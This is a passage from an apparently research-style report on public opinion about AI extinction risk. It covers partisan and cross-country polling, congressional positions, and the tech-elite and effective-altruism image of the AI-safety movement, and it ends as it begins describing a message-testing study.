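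Trump also seems to have influenced his opponents more than his supporters. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI policy. Republicans were much less sure, with 40% approving, 18% disapproving and 42% undecided, although 77% approved of his performance as president. Asked whether Trump puts innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know.

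Trump has sent mixed signals, generally opposing strict regulation but also signing an order that added some oversight of AI companies. Republicans who are unsure of his position have no clear cue from him to follow, which may be why conservatives' worry about extinction hasn't changed. Democrats may be reacting against him, much as Merkley and Stecula found Republicans reacting against Democratic leaders on climate. This is hard to prove, because 95% of Democrats disapprove of Trump's presidency and would probably disapprove of almost any AI policy he adopted.

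Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, so Trump can't have started their turn against AI. More plausibly, he kept their concern growing and gave Republicans a reason to worry less about AI in daily life.

The evidence that Democratic politicians led their voters is weaker. *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) used AI models to collect and score the public statements of every member of Congress in January 2026. Most of the members who expressed the strongest concern about a threat to humanity were Democrats, so a liberal who followed Congress closely could have heard the message before the summer. But there were few of them, and the search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 other members.

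Sanders became more outspoken later. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The declaration came after the November 2026 midterms, too late to affect a September poll. Politicians may also have been following voters who were already worried.

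If prominent Democrats had provoked a backlash, conservatives should have become less worried. The figure for conservatives fell by only one point in three years, well within the margin of error. Judging by the climate precedent, we would expect a Democratic champion to drive Republicans away, but that hadn't happened on this question by September 2026, perhaps because the champions weren't yet famous enough. A stronger test may come soon. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, notes that Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has said that the most advanced AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today."

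The summer's incidents came too late to have created the partisan gap, since YouGov had found the parties nine points apart early in the year, but they could have widened it. Democrats who already distrusted the AI companies and the president had more reason to take the warnings seriously than others who heard the same news, as Zaller's model would predict. The incidents didn't make Americans more pessimistic about every aspect of AI, though. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

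The best explanation for the rise in liberals' worry is probably their distrust of Trump and the AI companies, combined with a frightening summer in 2026. The polls don't show how much each contributed, because YouGov's comparison by ideology has data only from 2023 and September 2026. If most of the rise came before that summer, Trump's return would be the stronger explanation.

### Congress divides over data centres

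Members of Congress are divided over AI too, but along different lines from their voters. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on the magazine's scorecard, which rates every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on votes and public statements in five areas. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

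*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), a news summary of the scorecard's launch, gives national security averages of 3.9 for Democrats and 4.4 for Republicans. That gap is less than a third of the one on data centres. Both averages are on the booster side, so Democrats in Congress evidently care about competing with China too.

Data centres may divide the parties because Trump signalled his position so clearly, writing in August 2026 that communities should reject them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". They also involve known sites, tax breaks and electricity bills, so a member of Congress can take a position on them without deciding whether AI might escape human control. Voters are less divided on data centres than their representatives, since most people in both parties oppose having an AI data centre built nearby.

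*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* shows a much more partisan split. NOTUS editor Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite view. Members told Mathur that the parties had worked together more easily in 2024, when a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for the decline in cooperation.

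The two projects measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Mathur gave each member a single overall label, which a strong opinion about data centres or regulation could determine. She also included only members with enough of a record to classify, and they may be more partisan than their quieter colleagues. Newsweek's averages cover every member, so those who have said little about AI could bring the two parties' averages closer together.

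Both projects relied on judgement. After contacting the offices, Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" because their staff objected to the label. The only Republican office to object wanted a more positive label. Republican members seem comfortable being known as supporters of AI, but many Democrats are still wary of being known as opponents, even as their voters become more worried.

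Unlike either project, Roe's post separates catastrophe from other AI safety issues, and it shows where the parties diverge. It profiles 21 members of Congress who take seriously the prospect of AI that can match human thinking: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders. Sanders and nine of the Democrats voiced at least some concern about AI's dangers beyond the race with China. At most four of the Republicans did, among them Josh Hawley, a populist conservative, and the other six spoke only or mainly about the race. Believing that AI will be extremely powerful doesn't push a politician towards restraint if the main fear is that China will have it first. Roe warns that the scores are noisy, and with so few members a handful of speeches could change the pattern.

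Concern in Congress appears to have spread during 2026. In November, Amram counted 42 senators and 120 House members of the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House, and used a looser standard than Roe, so the increase is probably smaller than it looks. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found lawmakers under growing pressure to act but far apart on what to do.

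Voters haven't firmly assigned the issue to either party. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI, and 29% thought Republicans would. The other 29% saw no difference or had no opinion, the largest such share for any of the seven issues covered. Many people also don't hold their views on AI strongly. In Jain's poll, taken in May and June 2026, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it in their top two.

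## How does worry about AI catastrophe differ between countries?

In the six rich Western countries that Politico polled in 2026, most people saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Pollsters have rarely asked about extinction elsewhere. People in rich countries are somewhat more worried about AI in general than people in poorer ones, but much of that difference comes from a few English-speaking countries.

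### Extinction and loss of control

The best comparison is a poll that Public First, a British research firm, ran for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a Russian-language summary by Vesti.az, reports that 55% to 65% of respondents in each country called the risk that AI will destroy humanity moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, while 22% to 33% thought it very low or non-existent. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, puts the French figure at 62.3% and reports that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk.

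These majorities depend on counting people who called the risk "moderate" as worried. On average, 12% of respondents called the destruction of humanity almost inevitable and 25.8% called the risk moderate, which leaves roughly a fifth who called it substantial. Without the "moderate" answers, the worried share would be about a third.

Opinion on what to do was also similar across the six countries. In each, between 45.1% and 50.8% thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted more powerful models for their benefits.

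Comparisons between countries are scarce. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, has two groups of questions on extinction, with eight questions in total. Neither group covers more than two countries.

Public First has also surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. (It has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.) Just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Job losses, misuse and loss of human control were among the most common fears, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". GZERO Media doesn't break down the fear of losing control by country, so it could be much stronger in some places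 than in others.

### Worry about AI in general

Far more countries have data on general attitudes. Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, excited. In its 32-country survey of 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited.

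A year earlier, the average was 52% in an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The set of countries changes from year to year, so the two-point drop doesn't show that people worldwide became calmer.

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew asked its usual question, whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. The table groups the countries by World Bank income class and separates the English-speaking rich countries from the others.

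| Group | Countries | Median share more concerned than excited | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income, English-speaking | United States, Australia, Canada, Britain | 47% | 39–50% |
| Other high-income | Italy, Greece, Spain, Poland, France, Netherlands, Hungary, Sweden, Germany, Japan, Israel, South Korea | 33.5% | 16–50% |
| Middle-income | Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey, Nigeria, India | 31% | 19–48% |

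The median for all 16 high-income countries is 36%, five points above the middle-income median. Without the four English-speaking countries, the gap is two or three points. South Korea is a high-income country but has the least worried public in the survey, while middle-income Brazil is nearly as worried as the United States.

A second survey also shows a gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. The pollster Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental European countries. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% on the continent. Many people on the continent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, including 45% in Hungary and Italy and 41% in Germany.

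Dessewffy suggests that AI has harmed Europeans less so far, because job losses attributed to AI haven't begun in Europe and data centres have met little local opposition. Among Americans, 63% said a data centre next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. Britons and Americans also use AI less. For example, 37% of Britons used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. This lower use could be a result of their wariness as much as a cause.

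These general questions are poor substitutes for one about extinction. In the Pew survey, 29% of Germans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share among the six countries Politico also polled. Yet at least 55% of Germans in Politico's poll saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity. The alarming incidents of summer 2026 came between the two surveys and may explain part of the difference. But 53% of Germans also told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, and someone who expects great benefits from AI can still fear a disaster.

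### Rich countries and rich people

Worry about AI in general tends to be higher in richer countries but, within many countries, it is higher among less advantaged people. Poushter and colleagues found that in about half of the 25 countries they surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Poorer people were likewise gloomier in the American polls on daily life.

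An invented example shows why this is consistent. Suppose two countries have 100 people each, of whom 50 are well-off in the richer country and 20 in the poorer one.

| | Well-off people who worry | Other people who worry | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50% |
| Poorer country | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 32% |

Well-off people worry less about AI than poorer people in both countries, but worry is higher overall in the richer country because something about living there raises it among well-off and poorer people alike. A journalist who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that well-off people worry more. Statisticians call this mistake, inferring differences between individuals from differences between group averages, the ecological fallacy.

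It isn't clear why people in richer countries worry more. GZERO Media points to jobs, saying that people in advanced economies are especially worried about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level workers, while people in developing countries often expect it to bring growth and opportunity.

Age may also contribute. Older adults were more likely to be mainly concerned in 18 of Pew's 25 countries, and rich countries tend to have older populations. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. But Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, and only 28% of Japanese adults were mainly concerned.

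Awareness of AI does not explain why worry differs between countries. People in richer countries have heard much more about AI (the correlation between GDP per capita and the share who have heard a lot is 0.81). Within many countries, people who have heard a lot are more likely to be excited about it. If awareness had the same effect between countries, people in the richest countries would be the most excited, but they are not.

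People may also worry less about AI where they trust their government to control it. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 19% were mainly concerned about AI, while in Greece 22% trusted their country and 47% were mainly concerned. Australia doesn't fit this pattern, because 65% trusted their country but 49% were mainly concerned.

Some of the gap between rich and poor countries could come from how pollsters find respondents. Ipsos polls mostly online, which probably understates worry in poorer countries for the same reason that YouGov's online panel may understate it among poor Americans. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine of its middle-income countries, which may be why its gap is so small. But Pew's figures are also flawed, because about a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer when asked about concern and excitement.

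### Left and right outside the United States

In the United States, liberals have become more worried about extinction than conservatives, but no similar split is well documented abroad. Vesti.az reports that Politico concluded party preference made little difference to views of AI risk across its six countries. However, the only supporting figures Vesti.az gives are for Trump voters, so the claim is weakly supported for the other five countries.

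Dessewffy reports that majorities of progressive voters in Britain and the United States, up to 57%, saw AI's effects in general as harmful. The British left is therefore at least a few points more negative than Britons as a whole, 46% of whom saw AI as harmful. In Hungary, Poland and Spain, positive and neutral answers outnumbered negative ones among comparable voters. Dessewffy warns European progressives not to import a dispute in which "the left owns the fear and the right owns the future."

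Germany has more of a partisan pattern on AI safeguards. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an online survey from March 2024 in which 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans rated, from 1 to 7, how important various features were when choosing an AI service. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats gave higher ratings than other respondents to safety, defined as having measures in place to stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content. They also gave higher ratings to accuracy, reducing bias and promoting positive social values. The partisan gap on reducing bias was wider in Germany.

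Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think party leaders shaped these attitudes. Green supporters may instead have chosen their party because they already wanted technology under tighter control. Either way, a preference for chatbots that refuse to produce harmful content is a long way from a fear of extinction. Comparing one party with everyone else also doesn't show where the German right stands. (People who placed themselves further left were keener on safety too, but that is an average across the whole scale.)

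Outside Europe and North America, Pew's survey shows a large ideological division in Australia, though it concerns who should regulate AI. 53% of Australians on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 15% on the left. The right was also more trusting in Brazil, by 19 points, and in Japan, by 15. In Turkey the left was more trusting, at 30% compared with 16% of the right.

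These answers probably reflect feelings about America more than about AI. In every other country surveyed, people who viewed the United States favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Europeans' trust in the European Union as a regulator also varies with their political views. Among Germans, 43% of those favourable to the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those unfavourable to it. In Britain, 46% of supporters of Reform UK, also a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU to do so, compared with 63% of its opponents. People on the left and right who agree that AI is dangerous could therefore still disagree about which power should lead a treaty on it.

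### Is catastrophe a rich country's worry?

Some scholars and officials, especially from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), argue that rich countries set the AI agenda and neglect what matters elsewhere. Marie-Therese Png made a broad version of this argument in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), contrasting ideas of justice and rights in Southern scholarship with those that dominate Northern institutions.

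Applied to catastrophe, the criticism has two parts. The first is about priorities, because many people in poorer countries lack good access to AI in their own languages, and some already do badly paid work for the industry. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. The second is about power, because a limit on the most advanced AI could preserve the lead of the countries that already have it.

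Governments have shown the difference in emphasis in the names they chose for their AI summits. Britain called its 2023 summit the AI Safety Summit, and India called its 2026 summit in the same series the AI Impact Summit.

The usual reply is that an AI system beyond human control would endanger people everywhere, including those with no say in building it. Some governments of poorer countries have at least formally accepted that concern. At the British summit, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of their concern. Some researchers outside the rich countries also work on the problem, including those at the ILINA Program in Nairobi.

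Public opinion gives each side some support. In Public First's 15-country survey, Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of people in emerging economies think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. But 70% of its respondents overall, including majorities in almost every country surveyed, thought AI needed regulation, so hope for AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it.

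Hope about AI in a country doesn't necessarily mean low concern. Brazil was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's survey and among the most concerned in Pew's, where 48% were more concerned than excited. The two pollsters asked different questions, and neither result measures fear of catastrophe.

Better polling wouldn't settle the dispute over power. A Kenyan official who fears extinction might still reject a treaty that left the most advanced systems under American and Chinese control. Guaranteed access to safe systems and a vote on the limits would address that objection more directly than further evidence of the danger.

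## Why is AI catastrophe seen as a concern of the tech elite?

People at every income level worry about AI catastrophe, so its reputation as a concern of the tech elite must come from its campaigners. A small, highly educated community developed the idea, and people who made fortunes in technology funded much of its work. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies endorsed the warning while selling AI, which made it easy to suspect the motives of everyone who gave it. Some campaigners have since turned against those companies, but no poll seems to have measured whether this has changed how the public sees the campaigners.

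### Early writers and their patrons

Concern about AI catastrophe is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, and that such a machine would benefit people only if they could control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post, turned the idea into a cause in the 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control such machines, and his essays drew readers to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider audience.

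Some of the early money for work on AI risk came from people who were also investing in AI. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), a guide to the factions in the AI industry, the investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI $1.6 million, and Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind, which became one of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind and was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Although Thiel later distanced himself from MIRI's views, the people warning about AI and the people building it did largely belong to one circle, and an outsider could easily see that.

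By 2016, AI catastrophe was already seen as a concern of the tech elite. That year Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, complained in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences".

### Effective altruism and its donors

Effective altruists first concentrated on causes such as global poverty, and many later came to see advanced AI as more urgent. Their main funder for AI safety was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

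The table below lists some of the couple's gifts. Most of the figures come from Brendan Bordelon's 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives the sums for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks.

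| Recipient | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016–2020 | about $14.8 million | ITPro Today |
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million | Bordelon |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019–2021 | $97 million | Bordelon |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | Bordelon |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022–2023 | $14.7 million | Washington Examiner |
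| RAND Corporation, for AI and biosecurity | 2023 | $15.5 million | Bordelon |

These gifts total about $177 million, but the couple spent less than that on AI catastrophe. More than half of the total went to the Georgetown centre, a technology think tank whose spokeswoman told Bordelon that some of its researchers emphasise AI's present harms.

Some of the field's evidence came from the same network. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would fail to control AI and perish. ITPro Today reports that AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, had support from four organisations linked to effective altruism. This funding gives sceptics a reason to check how the group chose its respondents and worded its questions, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

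The people who joined the movement were unusually well educated. Of the 2,513 effective altruists in Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, over 90% had a degree or were studying for one, and 20% had taken their first degree at one of the world's top 20 universities. Most were men (71%) and most were white (87%). LessWrong's readers were similar, judging by *2022 Survey Results*, in which 83% of the roughly 180 who gave their race were white.

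Technical researchers were even more likely to be men. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) surveyed about 125 people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The write-up gives the share of men as 84% in one place and about 90% in another. Most respondents were under 30.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both lean left. In *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, 76.6% of effective altruists leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. About 55% of the alignment researchers surveyed called themselves progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. The elite image can therefore put off both conservatives, who may see a movement of left-leaning graduates, and socialists, who may see one that depends on billionaires' money, and both descriptions are partly true.

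All these surveys relied on volunteers, so they may miss people who are less involved. They are also better evidence of an educational elite than of a rich one, since a graduate student on a small grant can have an Oxford degree and very little money.

### From FTX to the extinction statement

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist, and his FTX Future Fund had been a major donor to AI safety. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

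Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but journalists began to mention him when explaining who worried about it. Bordelon introduced effective altruism to Politico's readers as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders used him as their example of the newly rich cryptocurrency investors who had taken up the cause in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023).

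The warnings became front-page news in March 2023, when Musk and other executives joined academics in signing an open letter, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most capable AI. Some people suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up, since he was reportedly about to start his own AI company.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signatories, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and president, Daniela Amodei. Many academics also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped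 make modern AI possible.

The warning was harder to dismiss as science fiction because the executives who signed it knew the technology and seemed to be speaking against their own interests. But their companies kept building the systems they had warned about, which gave anyone who distrusted the companies a reason to distrust the warning too.

### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing companies that develop advanced AI, also had one, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

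Bordelon also described close ties between the foundation and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021, and one of the foundation's officers sat on its board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the investment to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that the fellowship valued ideological diversity.

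Other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for fellows in Congress, which has few technical experts of its own. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, made the narrower objection that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests.

Other outlets split between these two views of the programme. Fortune (2023) said within days that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", while The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon as a bridge between policymakers and new technology. Few voters probably read these stories, which would have mattered more to the congressional staff and advocates who decide which groups to work with.

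### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into warnings. A critic who says a product could end the world is also telling people that it is extremely powerful. Vinsel's main targets were academics and journalists. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 essay in which he complained that scholars who denounce injustice often study hyped new technologies instead of the ones already causing harm.

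ITPro Today reports that many AI ethicists thought talk of apocalypse exaggerated AI's abilities and helped companies market it. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence years before anyone was selling chatbots, so advertising can't explain where the fear came from. Its use in advertising also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since a company can profit from a true statement. Vinsel's argument is strongest when a technology can't do what its sellers claim, but AI systems can now do much that sounded like hype in 2021.

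The warnings haven't made the people who run AI companies popular, either. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. The poll doesn't show what caused this distrust, but if the warnings were a campaign to win over the public, it doesn't seem to have worked.

The charge that these warnings are advertising is more plausible for investors than for customers. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).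 It's impossible to say how much the warnings contributed to that sum, but an investor who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may well expect it to make a great deal of money.

### Rules that only the largest companies can meet

Critics also suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because they want rules that will keep out competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench existing monopolies. Schneier and Sanders made the same argument about the rules that OpenAI and Meta were advocating in 2023.

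Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups building less dangerous systems wouldn't have to comply. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners".

To see where the disagreement lies, suppose a licence costs $10 million a year. If every AI company needs one, a giant with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million pays 50%. Raji would be right about that rule. Now suppose that only companies spending more than $500 million on training a model need a licence. The start-up pays nothing, and another $10 million is a small expense for a challenger that can afford such a model. The fee no longer protects the giants, but officials'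 discretion still might. If a regulator can refuse a licence or take two years to grant it, the companies that already have one gain a long lead.

If strict rules protected the largest companies, one would expect those companies to have lobbied for them, but their record is mixed. Schneier and Sanders report that large American companies asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its tightest rules, and the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. However, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the centre organised, also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Both charges could be true, since a company might oppose costly rules but support ones that hurt its rivals more than itself.

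Some smaller companies object to the influence of the largest ones even where no law requires licences. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models for others to adapt, criticised a report on AI companies' safety practices for penalising that approach. It told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is also a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Public standards written by an independent body might address that objection, but cheaper licences wouldn't.

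### A fear for the comfortable

Crawford also makes an argument about class in her 2016 article. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she suggests that "affluent white men" may see a superintelligent "apex predator" as the biggest threat because they face few others. People who already suffer discrimination have more immediate reasons to fear AI, such as biased hiring and policing. The historian David C. Brock calls fears like that of superintelligence "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face.

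Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that the idea of intelligence itself biases people's concerns about AI. In his account, people associate intelligence with the professional class, which misdirects their concerns. They also equate it with dominance, which encourages them to fear that a more intelligent machine would rule over them.

The community surveys show that Crawford's description fits the early campaigners well, but not the wider public, because poorer and nonwhite Americans worry about extinction roughly as much as other Americans. The poor would also be the least able to protect themselves in a catastrophe that didn't kill everyone.

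The timing of the danger matters too. If superintelligence is a century away, someone who worries about it is neglecting people who need help now. But many campaigners think it could arrive within years. If so, the people at risk are mostly the same people who face biased hiring and policing. Critics can still reject that forecast, but they need evidence to show it is wrong, and the campaigners' incomes aren't evidence either way.

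Limited political attention is a harder problem. Although Schneier and Sanders side with the people working on present harms, they say society can tackle more than one problem at a time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was less hopeful about Congress. He told Bordelon there was a sense of having only "one shot" at technology policy before lawmakers lost interest. If so, rules meant to prevent extinction could displace rules against discrimination, even if both dangers are real. That fear helped turn fairness researchers against AI safety researchers.

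### Insiders turn on the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Such a warning is difficult to dismiss as advertising when it comes from someone who has just left the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* followed on 18 November. The Center for AI Safety, which had collected the signatures of Anthropic's leaders in 2023, now called their company "not a safe AI company". Its announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), attacks the gap between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. The centre also objects that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if the risks became too great.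 Anthropic has long explained its role by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety-minded companies should be among those leading its development.

The signers disagree about almost everything else. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Émile P. Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI's present harms; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon's signature shows that people can oppose Anthropic without fearing catastrophe.

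The coalition spans a much wider range of opinion than of class. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, and its website displays 92 of them. Nearly half of these are professors, and many of the others run companies or nonprofits. The head of the Authors Guild, a professional association for writers, is included, but nobody is listed as representing a trade union.

Critics like these could separate the fear of AI catastrophe from the AI companies in the public's mind. Most Americans distrust the companies' leaders, so a warning against those leaders may persuade people who would ignore a warning from them. The criticism could also backfire, because someone who hears that the best-known safety-minded company is unsafe might decide that all talk of AI safety is branding. An opponent could also point out that the Center for AI Safety took money from a foundation whose main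 donor invested in Anthropic, and present the dispute as a quarrel within the elite.

Even if the criticism works, it will probably do less to change the concern's association with educated people than its association with companies. Coxon is credible because he worked at two leading AI companies, and the professors because of their expertise. A survey like the one Pearson and colleagues ran on environmentalists could measure the change by asking people whom they picture when they hear that AI could end humanity. If they picture a professor or a former AI researcher instead of a chief executive, the concern will no longer be associated with the industry but will still be associated with an elite. The class coding would be weakening only if more people pictured someone like themselves.

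## Has the elite image, or the talk of extinction, cost the cause support?

Talk of extinction has probably lost the AI safety movement some activists, because people are more willing to sign a petition or write to a politician about other dangers of AI. But it doesn't seem to have made people agree with the movement much less, since those who read about extinction become more worried about it and stay worried about AI's other harms. The elite image's effect on support is unknown, because nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about extinction persuades fewer people when it comes from a billionaire. Two AI bills in California provide some indirect evidence that the strictness of the demands mattered more than who made them.

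### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (here, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

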